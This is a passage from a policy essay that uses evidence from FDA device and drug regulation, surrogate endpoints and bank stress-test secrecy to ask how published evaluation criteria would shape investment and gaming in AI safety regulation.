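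However, the timing fits this explanation poorly. Papers from 2008 and 2009, at the height of the uncertainty, showed no clear drop. The largest drop was for papers from 2012, after the draft guidance came out, and the patents that could have cited them came even later. The draft may have settled too little to restore confidence, or companies may have needed years to restart abandoned projects. But a surge of interest in synthetic biology among inventors would produce the same gap without any effect from the FDA.

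Kwon and colleagues also report that companies made three submissions for premarket approval of products with "nano" in their name or description in the year before the draft guidance, and 15 in the year after. The total number of submissions hardly changed. This is what one would expect if companies had been waiting for the promised guidance. However, the numbers are small, and looking for a word in a product's name or description is a crude way to identify a technology.

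It is also debatable whether the 2007 report made matters less clear. Before it, companies did not know whether the FDA would create a separate regime for nanomedicine, and in the report the FDA said it saw no need for one. The promise of guidance may have delayed investment more than the warning did, since it gave companies a reason to expect an answer.

### When the regulator asks for less evidence

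Published guidelines might speed up approval by making requirements clearer or lighter. Cases in which the FDA reduced the evidence it required help us judge how much the second possibility matters. Rogers studied device types that the agency moved to a lower class. The agency moved twelve of them, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Their makers no longer had to go through premarket approval and could instead show that a new product was equivalent to an existing one.

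These were established products, and companies could not easily predict when the FDA would act. The change for contact lenses, for example, took nearly a decade. Rogers compared the twelve types with similar ones that stayed in their class, and found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the change. Afterward, patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by roughly 140% to 315%, from averages of eight patents and one submission a year for each type. The number of companies submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose by 600%, from about one company per device type every ten years to seven.

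Lighter requirements therefore had a large effect on investment in products. Part of that effect probably came from clarity, because a Class II applicant can aim to match an approved product, which is a more definite target than "safe and effective". The companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. Inexperienced companies would benefit most from clearer requirements, but they are also likely to be the least able to afford a long approval process.

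Some of Rogers's other results have changed as the data improved. The 2023 version, which the Cato Institute summarized, used claims from one university hospital system and found that the price of medical procedures fell by 40% after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version uses a much broader set of insurance claims and finds no clear change in price.

Reports of serious injuries did not change consistently after these moves, although the preferred estimate suggests that hospitalisations increased. Safety results were better for lower-risk products such as ventilator tubing, which the FDA moved from Class II to Class I. Hospitalisations fell by 61% to 71% relative to comparable devices, and inventors became about twice as likely to mention safety in their patents. The number of new companies filing patents rose by 72%. Overall patenting rose by about 62%, though this increase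 was not statistically clear in the comparison Rogers prefers.

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in injuries after deregulation mainly to liability. In the 1990s, a company that had met the Class II requirements could often use this as a defence when an injured patient sued. A company whose device was moved to Class I lost that defence, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved more among large companies, which cannot escape damages through bankruptcy as easily as small ones. Safety did not improve when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after their makers had already lost the defence.

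This supports the argument that courts can create demand for safety, but it also shows a drawback of official acceptance. If meeting a regulator's criteria protects a company from lawsuits, the company has less reason to look for dangers the criteria do not cover.

Rogers's results apply to the kinds of device that the FDA thought safe enough to move to a lower class. Rogers estimates that a device type must be about 30 years old before moving it from Class III to Class II starts to reduce the share of its reported incidents that are serious. By that age, companies and regulators understand how it fails. Frontier AI models are much younger, and people are still discovering new ways they fail, so the case for asking their developers for less evidence is weaker.

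### When testing supports a market

Testing requirements can also make products more valuable, because buyers learn which ones work. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied this effect in the market for coronary stents between 2004 and 2013. The FDA required evidence that a stent was safe and effective. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certified only its safety, so companies could usually start selling there without a large trial.

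European doctors could choose from an average of 39 stents, compared with 11 in the United States. Stents that reached both markets were available in Europe ten months earlier. But European doctors had less evidence about the stents they used. Researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold solely in the EU, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved. The published trials averaged 280 patients for the EU-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones.

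Grennan and Town studied how European doctors responded when a stent already on sale in Europe was going through an American trial. Use of these stents grew and became steadier over time, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the results. Stents without an American trial showed neither pattern. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from ordinary use, since nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to the patient's outcome.

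From these patterns, Grennan and Town built a model of the market to estimate what would happen under other rules. Without any European testing, the market for stents would shrink significantly, because doctors would be wary of products whose quality they could not judge. The best policy for Europe would have been to require trials at least 16 or 17 months longer than it did, about what the FDA already required. European patients also benefited from tests that their own regulators did not require. They estimate that welfare in Europe would have fallen by 6.4% if the United States had lowered its requirements to the European level.

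Compulsory trials therefore seem to have protected the stent market from a milder version of Akerlof's lemons problem. The conclusion about removing all testing is the least certain, because both regions always required proof of safety, so the model has to extrapolate beyond anything that happened. Stent buyers are also unusually expert. Heart specialists follow trial results closely, while a company choosing an AI system may have nobody who can interpret an audit of the system's internals.

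The findings on stents and reclassified devices are compatible. Contact lenses and ventilator tubing were mature products, so another trial would have revealed little about them, while stents were changing quickly and differed widely in quality. Stringent requirements are more valuable when people still have more to learn about a product, but neither finding supports keeping the requirements unclear.

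### The EU Medical Device Regulation

The EU later tightened its rules for devices through the Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reviewed 93 documents on the regulation and a companion law for diagnostic tests. The new rules require more evidence, which raises costs and lengthens approval times, and they have strained the capacity of the notified bodies. The reported median time from application to certificate is 19 to 22 months for devices. Surveys of manufacturers also show companies moving their first approvals and launches out of the EU. This reverses the earlier pattern, in which European doctors received new stents ten months before Americans.

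Unclear criteria are only one possible explanation for this. The European Commission's evaluation found that member states applied the legal requirements inconsistently, and that assessment was too complex and costly. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* applies Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and uncertain application requirements to medical software, and reports that a lack of knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market. But the requirements also became stricter at the same time, and the notified bodies had too few staff. Launch figures alone are not enough to tell whether a company that launches in the United States first is avoiding vague requirements, expensive ones or a queue.

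Sales growth does not settle the question either. Azamatov and colleagues found that sales of the device types with the heaviest evidence requirements were growing at mid-single-digit rates, while sales of digital health and wearable products, which mostly face lighter requirements, grew fastest. They infer that the requirements affect which companies can take part in the most regulated areas more than they slow the industry as a whole. This is plausible, but sales of wearable monitors might have grown under any rules.

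The EU has started to correct some of these problems. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision that would simplify procedures, set legal time limits and create faster routes for breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions. It would also clarify how the device rules fit with the AI Act for companies whose medical AI has to satisfy both. A separate regulation, published in May 2026, sets a maximum time for each stage of an assessment and requires notified bodies to publish how long their assessments take and what they cost. It applies from 25 February 2027, so nobody can measure its effects yet.

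Under the time limits, companies will know when to expect an answer, but not which evidence will produce a favourable one. The limits could still encourage investment by making the wait less expensive. They will also give researchers an unusually useful comparison, because they change the length of the process while leaving the required evidence largely unchanged. If companies bring their launches back to Europe after February 2027, before the wider revision takes effect, delay was probably a large part of the problem. If they don't, the more likely cause is the amount of evidence required or uncertainty about what counts.

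### Investment in products and investment in proof

All these studies measure products, or inventions that could lead to products, by counting approvals, patents, new companies and sales. None measures how much companies spent on inventing better ways to show that a device is safe, and that spending can move in the opposite direction from investment in products.

When the FDA moved a device type from Class III to Class II, submissions rose to between 2.4 and 4.2 times their earlier level. The survey Rogers cites suggests that the cost of satisfying the FDA fell from about $75 million to $24 million per device. If those averages applied to the twelve types, total spending on regulatory evidence could have fallen by about a quarter or risen by about a third, even though investment in products rose sharply either way. Most of that spending would have paid for familiar tests.

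Shorter approval times also don't show whether published guidelines lead companies to invest in better tests. The approval times in Stern's data may have fallen because companies now knew which tests to run on a stent. Companies might then have spent money on improving those tests, or they might have stopped looking for better ones because the FDA had told them what was enough. Approval times would fall in either case. For AI, a shorter wait after a regulator publishes its criteria would show that developers can get models to market faster, but not whether anyone had become more willing to pay for an audit of a model's internals that the criteria did not mention.

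## Does investment follow when a new kind of evidence is accepted? Evidence from drug approval

The device studies were about approving products, but in drug regulation the FDA sometimes accepts a testing method. It may accept a blood test result instead of waiting years to see which patients survive, or consider results from a chip lined with human liver cells alongside results from animals. An audit of an AI model's internals would need this kind of acceptance.

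Economists have closely studied how the standard of evidence affects which drugs companies test, because they can roughly estimate what a trial costs and what an approval is worth.

### How a threshold decides who applies

A useless drug can look effective in a trial by luck. The FDA limits this risk with a p-value threshold, which fixes how often a useless drug would pass. A lower threshold makes the test stricter.

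Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, treats the choice of threshold as a game between a regulator and a company that knows more than the regulator about its own drug. The company pays for a trial if the chance of passing, multiplied by the value of approval, exceeds the cost. The regulator can therefore deter companies from testing useless drugs by keeping those drugs' chance of passing below the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, a company with a useless drug expects to gain from a trial whenever its chance of passing is above 5%.

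The rule suits a pessimistic regulator. Good drugs are scarce and bad ones are easy to propose, so a regulator that makes bad applications profitable may receive many of them. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) estimates the ratio at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large trial that normally precedes approval. On that estimate, the usual 5% threshold is stricter than needed to deter applications for useless drugs of average commercial value.

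An approval standard that deters companies from testing useless drugs of average value may not deter them when approval is worth much more. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million trial that passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones. If approval brings $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it does not run it. If approval brings $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average from the same trial, so it runs it. If 20 useless drugs are then tested for every effective one, 56% of the drugs that pass will be useless.

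They also work out what a company could expect from testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's requirements, if the trials cost $50 million in total:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
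| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The criterion in the last row is looser than the FDA's normal practice. Companies rarely know that a drug is useless, and a company that knowingly tested a placebo would also risk lawsuits, damage to its reputation and insurers refusing to pay. But companies have many abandoned drug candidates, and a loose criterion gives them a reason to retest some of them.

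All three requirements in the table are clear, so clarity does not keep bad evidence out, and neither does vagueness. A company that thinks a placebo's chance of passing is equally likely to be 1% or 9% will behave as if the chance were 5%. A test deters the company by being strict relative to the money at stake.

This is a problem for AI, because many safety tests cost far less than a drug trial. If a test costs $100,000 and passing it is worth $100 million, the regulator has to keep an unsafe model's chance of passing below one in a thousand to make trying unprofitable. A developer may also be able to repeat the test. An unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each independent attempt has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. An expensive audit of the model's internals would discourage such attempts more, but only if the developer couldn't buy another audit after failing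 the first.

Bates and colleagues propose tying the reward to the strength of the evidence. The regulator would cap what a company may earn from its product and raise the cap for stronger results, so that a useless product could earn, on average, no more than its trial cost. After a $50 million trial, for instance, a result that a useless drug would produce only once in 100 attempts could earn the company a licence worth up to $5 billion. The company could choose how the cap varied with the result, as long as it kept to that limit on average earnings. The FDA does not limit drug profits, but an AI regulator could apply the idea by limiting how widely a developer may release a model. The proposal also covers evidence that a company gathers in stages, which *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) studies further.

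A regulator can also be too strict. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a company that decides both whether to apply and how many patients to enrol. They look for the threshold at which a company would just break even on a drug no better than existing treatments. Any stricter threshold only deters companies with better drugs, because the others already have nothing to gain by applying. Using rough public figures, they find that this threshold is about 5% for drugs with typical revenue and between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug expected to earn $5 billion.

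The regulator would have trouble noticing its mistake, since it never hears about drugs whose makers don't apply. When it relaxes the threshold, the share of good applicants that fail can rise, because companies with only slightly better drugs start to apply and those drugs often fail their trials. An official who looked only at the applications on file could conclude that the change had made the test less accurate.

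### Faster evidence about cancer drugs

The strongest evidence that acceptance moves research money comes from cancer drugs. To win approval for one, a company usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. This can be quick if most patients would otherwise die within a year or two, but it may take more than a decade if most would survive for many years. One trial in advanced prostate cancer took three years, while a trial in early-stage prostate cancer took 18. The company's patents keep running during the trial, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent, when it could earn the most.

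Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research*, asked whether this delay leads companies to neglect some patients. They matched American clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, defined by the type and stage of their cancer. There were nearly 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread widely, about 10% of whom survived five years, and just over 6,000 for patients whose cancer was still in one place, about 70% of whom did. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials.

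Early cancers might be harder to treat, or their patients less willing to pay. To test this, Budish and colleagues used leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about because it predicts that outcome. In blood cancers, doctors can check whether the disease has receded by counting cells in the blood and bone marrow. The FDA relied on surrogates for 92% of the blood cancer drugs in the study's approval data, compared with 53% of other cancer drugs.

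Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. Adjusting for market size reduces the difference to between 59% and 78%. The number of trials for blood cancers did not fall as survival improved. Among cancers that killed patients quickly, where a surrogate would save little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials in this group too.

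This is good evidence that acceptance caused investment, although the FDA did not choose blood cancers at random. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the wait by one year raises research investment by 7% to 23%. They also estimate that the longer delays for other cancers led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone.

However, the change was in how long it took to meet the criterion. Survival is about as clear a criterion as a regulator could set, and companies still avoided it where it took too long. AI developers might respond similarly if a regulator accepted a test of model internals that took a week instead of three months, but we would learn little from this about how they respond to vague criteria.

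The extra money also went more into drugs than into methods of measuring their effects. When Sidney Farber tried an early chemotherapy on children with leukaemia in the 1940s, doctors could already follow the disease by counting white blood cells. This surrogate came from ordinary medical practice, and companies later used it because the FDA would accept it. Governments paid for much of the slowest research. As survival improved, the number of privately funded trials fell more steeply than the number of publicly funded ones, and almost every trial longer than 20 years, the length of a patent, had public funding. Each of the six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer depended on either a surrogate or publicly funded trials.

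A quicker test is useful only if it predicts the outcomes people care about. According to *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers*, 12% of recent randomised trials in blood cancers use survival as their main measure, compared with 35% for solid tumours. RAPS's *Researchers Question FDA's Use of Surrogate Endpoints* reports that critics warned the FDA "may be approving many costly, toxic drugs that do not improve overall survival". The FDA replied that people with life-threatening diseases need new treatments quickly.

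The additional trials using the older blood cancer measures seem to have produced treatments that worked. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers the gains were concentrated among the deadliest.

### The FDA's qualification programme

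The FDA can accept a surrogate for a single drug, or it can qualify the measurement for any company to use. It qualifies biomarkers, which are measurable signs of what is happening in the body, through its Biomarker Qualification Program. Each qualification applies only to a stated "context of use". For example, the FDA might qualify a protein in the urine as an early warning of kidney damage in drug trials, but not as evidence that a kidney drug works.

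Congress set out the process in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The applicant first sends a letter of intent describing the biomarker and its proposed use, then a qualification plan for the evidence it will collect, and finally a full package containing the results. The FDA has to accept each submission before the applicant can move on. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the agency proposed to review the letter in three to four months, the plan in six to eight and the package in eight to ten. The FDA's reviews would therefore take at most 22 months in total.

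Few projects have completed the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program. According to Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), 61 had entered the programme by July 2025 and eight had qualified. About half had not got past the letter of intent. According to the same organisation's *Data Driven Insights the Biomarker Qualification Program*, none of the eight had qualified under the process Congress created in 2016. Applicants took a median of 31 months to develop a qualification plan, and 47 months to develop one for a surrogate endpoint. The FDA took a median of 14 months to review a plan, twice its target.

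At the end of 2025, the FDA qualified three biomarkers in two months after qualifying none since 2018. AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* gives the new total as 11. Five of these measure safety and only one is a surrogate endpoint.

The pioneer disadvantage explains part of the poor record, because competitors can use the evidence that one company or consortium has paid for. FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program* also explains that qualification covers the biomarker itself, not a particular test for it. A firm could spend years proving the value of a biomarker, and a rival could then sell a cheaper test for it. If AI regulators copied this arrangement, a small assurance firm could win acceptance for internals audits in general and gain no advantage over other firms that offer them.

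Instead of seeking qualification, a drug company can ask the FDA to accept a biomarker for its own drug, which is easier, usually faster, and keeps the company's data private. Friends of Cancer Research, a group that campaigns for faster development of cancer drugs, reports that companies are unsure whether the officials who review individual drugs will rely on a qualified biomarker or ask for more evidence. The group argues that this doubt and the unclear evidence requirements discourage companies from applying for qualification. Staff from several drug companies, which would benefit from an easier process, helped prepare the group's proposals, but the low completion rate for qualification supports its complaint.

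The programme also has no dedicated funding. Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives* describes a proposal to fund it from the fees that drug companies pay the FDA, in return for firm deadlines. By June 2026 the agency and the industry had finished negotiating the next round of fees but had not published the terms.

The only surrogate to qualify so far, bone density at the hip, shows how much work acceptance can take. The obvious way to test a drug for osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is to count fractures. Such a trial can need more than 16,000 patients and last five years, which has made new drugs extremely expensive to develop. In 2013 a group called SABRE set out to show that a bone density scan could replace counting fractures. It gathered data from about 15 companies, covering 52 trials and 160,000 patients, according to UCSF,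 where one of its leaders works. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health made the formal request, and the FDA (2025) qualified the measure on 19 December 2025.

SABRE mostly reused trials that companies had already paid for to get their own drugs approved. No single company had to finance the case for the surrogate from scratch, but it still took 12 years. *Proxy Praxis*, from the science policy think tank IFP, notes that the FDA still relies largely on case-by-case negotiation, which the qualification programme was supposed to replace. The biotechnology company Entera Bio used such negotiation to get the FDA's agreement to a trial based on bone density in July 2025, five months before the FDA qualified the surrogate, according to the company's announcement carried by Reuters, *FDA Qualifies Total Hip BMD as Regulatory Endpoint* (2025).

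At least one company was therefore ready to invest before the general decision. If other companies start osteoporosis trials over the next few years, qualification will probably be a major reason, because the cost of counting fractures was an obvious obstacle.

### Minimal residual disease

Researchers won acceptance for another cancer measure without going through the qualification programme. The measure is used in multiple myeloma, a cancer of plasma cells, a type of white blood cell, in the bone marrow. For years, companies won early approval for myeloma drugs by reporting the overall response rate, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount. The drugs have since improved, and HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of MRD and Complete Response* (2026) reports that response rates now commonly exceed 60% to 70% in patients whose disease has returned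 or resisted treatment, and reach about 90% in new patients. When nearly all patients respond, the response rate cannot show which of two good drugs is better.

Myeloma usually comes back because a few cancer cells survive treatment. Doctors call these cells minimal residual disease, or MRD. Laboratories look for them in a bone marrow sample, either by flow cytometry, which identifies cells by the markers on their surface, or by reading the cells' DNA. The best tests can find one cancer cell among 100,000 or more healthy ones. A patient is "MRD-negative" if the test finds no cancer cells.

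To use MRD negativity as a surrogate, researchers had to show that MRD-negative patients did better in the long run. One trial was not enough to show this, so two teams pooled patient data from many. *FDA Issues Guidance on MRD, CR Outcomes for Multiple Myeloma Approvals* (Conroy, 2026) mentions that the pooled analyses linked MRD to outcomes such as how long patients lived without their disease getting worse. The link was strong for individual patients but weaker across trials, where the analyses tested whether a drug that produced more MRD-negative patients also delayed the disease for longer. A surrogate needs this trial-level link, because a test can identify patients who will do well anyway without showing whether the drug helped them.

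The FDA presented the evidence to its panel of outside cancer experts on 12 April 2024, and the panel agreed unanimously that MRD was acceptable for accelerated approval, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA proposes new endpoints for multiple myeloma drug trials*. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, while the company completes the research to confirm that benefit. The weaker link across trials was easier to accept because this later research could expose a mistake.

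The FDA took another 21 months to publish written criteria, releasing *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) as a draft in January 2026. The draft gives recommendations on trial design, statistics and the quality of the laboratory tests. The FDA prefers randomised trials but allows trials without a comparison group in some cases. The draft does not bind the agency or anyone else, and the FDA still encourages companies to discuss their plans with it early, according to Targeted Oncology (2026). RAPS's *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance* reports that people who commented on the draft wanted more examples and asked the FDA to extend it to other blood cancers.

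Investment in the method clearly came before acceptance. The teams could pool the results only because companies and academic groups had been paying for MRD tests in their trials for years, when the FDA would not approve a drug on that basis. They paid because the results helped doctors judge how a patient was doing and helped companies choose which drugs to pursue. A company may also have hoped that the FDA would eventually accept the measure, which made each test a cheap way to gain a chance at faster approval.

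Acceptance should have more effect on what companies do next, because they can now plan a whole trial around MRD and expect an answer years sooner. But any rise in the number of myeloma trials since 2024 will be hard to attribute to the panel's vote, because several new types of myeloma treatment were attracting money at the same time.

The history of MRD also gives us less reason to fear that an official measure will be permanent. The response rate was well established and companies knew how to use it, but the FDA began to replace it after it stopped being informative. Drug companies had a strong reason to help, because the response rate could no longer show that their newest drugs were better. AI developers whose models all pass the same safety test would have less reason to ask for a harder one.

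### Alternatives to animal testing

Companies normally test a new drug's safety in animals before giving it to people. These tests are expensive and their results are often misleading, since a drug that is harmless to a rat or a monkey can still damage a human liver. One alternative is the organ chip, a piece of clear plastic about the size of a memory stick. Fluid flows through tiny channels in the chip lined with human cells, which behave more like a working organ than cells in a dish do.

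Researchers at Harvard's Wyss Institute described a lung on a chip in 2010. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Defense Department's research agency soon committed about $140 million together to developing organ chips, with advice from the FDA. Emulate, a company that grew out of the Wyss Institute, raised another $82 million from investors in 2021. The FDA had not yet qualified any organ chip, and American law still required companies to test new drugs on animals.

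The law and the agency then changed in several steps:

- **2020:** The FDA opened ISTAND, a pilot programme for methods that do not fit its other qualification programmes. It has the same three stages as biomarker qualification.
- **December 2022:** Congress removed the requirement for animal tests, so companies could rely on cell tests, organ chips or computer models if the FDA found them adequate.
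- **September 2024:** The FDA accepted Emulate's liver chip into ISTAND, the first organ chip to get that far. It had accepted a letter of intent, which is only the first stage.
- **April 2025:** The FDA published a roadmap for making animal studies the exception within three to five years, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs made from proteins of the immune system.
- **December 2025:** Draft guidance told companies when they could shorten or skip long toxicity studies in monkeys for some of these antibodies.

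Public funders and private investors therefore committed money long before the regulator acted. Emulate could also sell to drug companies without the FDA's permission, because a company can use a liver chip to drop dangerous drugs early, whatever it later submits to the agency. Emulate's researchers tested 870 chips with 27 drugs. The chips identified 87% of the drugs known to harm the liver and flagged none of the others. The researchers estimated that this accuracy could be worth $3 billion a year to the industry by helping companies choose which drugs to develop. That benefit wouldn't depend on FDA acceptance, though 27 drugs is a small sample and the researchers had an interest in a high estimate.

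There are signs that the roadmap also affected investment. Shares in Charles River Laboratories, a large provider of animal testing, fell by more than a quarter when the FDA announced the roadmap. Later in 2025, the NIH committed $87 million to a centre to develop standard organoids, small clusters of human cells that imitate organs. Neither is clear evidence, because share prices reflect expected sales, and the NIH belongs to the same government department as the FDA and was pursuing the same policy.

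The FDA can also change spending without qualifying a new method. In its antibody guidance, it tells companies that some monkey studies are unnecessary, which can free money that they may spend on organ chips or just keep. Either way, the guidance would reduce the advantage animal tests have had as the only kind of evidence companies could be confident the agency would accept.

### Aducanumab

A regulator can also accept a surrogate too easily. People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Many researchers believed that removing the clumps would slow the disease, but several drugs that targeted amyloid had failed to help patients. Biogen tested another, aducanumab, in two large trials but stopped both in March 2019, when an early analysis suggested they would fail. After looking at further data, the company argued that patients on the high dose had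 declined more slowly in one trial. The other trial showed no benefit.

The FDA consulted its panel of outside experts in November 2020. Ten of the 11 who voted said that the favourable trial was not adequate evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. FDA officials told the panel that they were not relying on amyloid as a surrogate. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, and three panel members resigned. The agency based the approval on the drug's removal of amyloid, which it considered reasonably likely to help patients.

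Aducanumab reliably removed amyloid, but its effect on memory was doubtful, so changing the endpoint from memory to amyloid greatly improved its odds. In Tetenov's terms, a drug that only cleared amyloid would have almost no chance of passing a strict test of memory but would almost certainly pass a test of amyloid. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the regulator needs an ineffective drug's chance of passing to be below 5%. Bates and colleagues cite aducanumab as a real case of approval on the loose evidence in the last row of their table, which is one success in two trials.

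Biogen had finished its large trials before the FDA accepted amyloid as evidence, so acceptance did not cause the original investment. Its competitors had also begun their main trials, Eisai for lecanemab in 2019 and Eli Lilly for donanemab in 2020. The FDA's decision did change how companies used their evidence. Within weeks, Lilly announced it would seek accelerated approval for donanemab based on amyloid, without waiting for its large trial to finish.

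In later trials, lecanemab removed amyloid and slowed patients' decline by 27% over 18 months, a modest benefit, and donanemab also slowed the disease. Amyloid may therefore be a useful surrogate for some drugs. In 2021, however, the FDA had no convincing evidence that removing amyloid helped patients, and the later results do not show that aducanumab worked.

Biogen also earned much less from the FDA's acceptance than it had hoped. It first priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Several large hospitals declined to offer it, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for it only in clinical trials. Biogen halved the price but still sold very little, and it abandoned the drug in January 2024.

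## Are published criteria gamed? Evidence from bank capital models and stress tests

Banking is a better place than medicine to look for gaming, and to find out whether keeping a test secret prevents it. A bank that knows how its regulator measures risk can swap its loans, buy temporary protection or skew its own risk estimates until the result improves, whereas a drug company can do little to change how its drug works to suit a test. AI developers are in much the same position as banks, because they can train a model on any test they know.

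### Banks' own models and the regulator's stress test

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profits it has kept. Capital absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount. Banks usually prefer to hold less, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, writes international standards for how much capital banks need. Under its first accord, in 1988, nearly every loan to a company needed capital worth 8% of the loan, however safe the borrower was. The second accord, Basel II, published in 2004, let a bank use its own risk models if its supervisor approved them. The bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default within a year, and a published formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. Some banks are also allowed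 to estimate how much they would lose after a default.

Suppose a bank has €10 billion of company loans that need €800 million of capital under the standard rules. If its own model halves the requirement, the bank can use the other €400 million to support a further €10 billion of similar lending. The reward for getting a model approved was large and banks could calculate it in advance, so they had good reason to hire statisticians and collect records of past defaults. But the reward grew as the model's risk estimates fell, so supervisors had to make sure the estimates were accurate.

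In a stress test, regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in an imaginary crisis. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, worked at the US Treasury when officials ran the first American test in 2009. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) recounts that the officials wrote a scenario worse than forecasters expected and used economic models to estimate the losses it would cause at each of 19 large institutions. Ten of them had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine found private money within six months.

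The test is now annual, and the Federal Reserve projects most of the losses with its own models. Since 2020 the result has set part of each bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. If a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets in the test, for example, its buffer is 3% plus a year's planned dividends. A bank that could predict the Federal Reserve's models exactly could choose assets that lower the buffer.

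### Why a regulator might keep its model secret

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyze whether a regulator should show banks its model before the test. They consider a bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its model. The bank always wants the risky asset, because others bear part of the losses if the bank gets into trouble. Society gains from the purchase only if the asset would hold enough of its value in a crisis.

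After the bank has chosen, the regulator compares its estimate with a pass mark. If the risky asset fails, the bank has to replace it with the safe one and bears a further cost, such as a fall in its share price. The bank therefore buys the asset only if

p × u ≥ (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance of passing, u is the bank's gain if the asset passes, and c is the cost of failing.

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether the asset will pass. The bank then ignores its own knowledge and buys every asset that will pass, including those it knows are bad. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a Duke University summary for a wider audience, Leitner and Williams compare this to giving the bank a green light.

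If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the bank has to rely on what it knows about an asset's quality. A good asset is more likely to get a good estimate, so the bank buys only assets above a certain quality. It becomes choosier as the pass mark or the cost of failing rises. Eventually it turns down assets that would have benefited society, because the regulator's model might misjudge them. Leitner and Williams cite evidence of a similar effect outside stress tests, where uncertainty about the rules for "qualified mortgages" seems to have led American banks to lend less.

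The numbers in this example are invented. A bank is considering 100 good assets, each worth $1 million to society, and 100 bad ones, each costing society $1 million. The bank gains $0.8 million from any asset that passes. The regulator passes assets that its model scores as high or medium.

| Regulator's score | Good assets | Bad assets |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 |
| Medium | 40 | 15 |
| Low | 20 | 75 |

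If the regulator publishes the scores, the bank buys the 80 good and 25 bad assets that will pass, for a net benefit to society of $55 million. If the scores are secret and each asset that fails costs the bank $0.4 million, the bank buys an asset only if it has at least a one-in-three chance of passing. Good assets have an 80% chance and bad ones 25%, so the bank buys only good assets. Eighty of them pass, and society gains $80 million.

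Now suppose failing costs the bank $4 million. The bank then needs an 83% chance of passing to buy an asset. Even a good asset's chance is lower than that, so the bank buys nothing and society gains nothing. Publishing the scores would be better, but the regulator could also keep them secret and make the test easier. If the regulator also passed one in five low-scoring assets, a good asset's chance of passing would rise to 84% and a bad one's to 40%. The bank would again buy only good assets, and society would gain $84 million.

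Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, a regulator that can set the pass mark freely always does better with secrecy than with full publication, because secrecy deters gaming and an easier test removes the excess caution that secrecy causes. This result can break down if the regulator must apply one pass mark to banks that differ widely in how much they fear failing the test. A mark low enough to reassure the most fearful bank will let the least fearful one take bad risks.

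This exception probably matters for AI. A failed test could ruin a small company with one model, while a large developer might just release its next model a few months later. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark may suit a few companies with similar resources, but it would be a poor template for rules that cover every company.

### When to reveal part of the model

A regulator can also give banks only some information about its model. In the version Leitner and Williams study most closely, the regulator promises to announce when its model gives an asset a particularly high score. Otherwise it stays silent, and the bank infers that the asset is more likely to fail.

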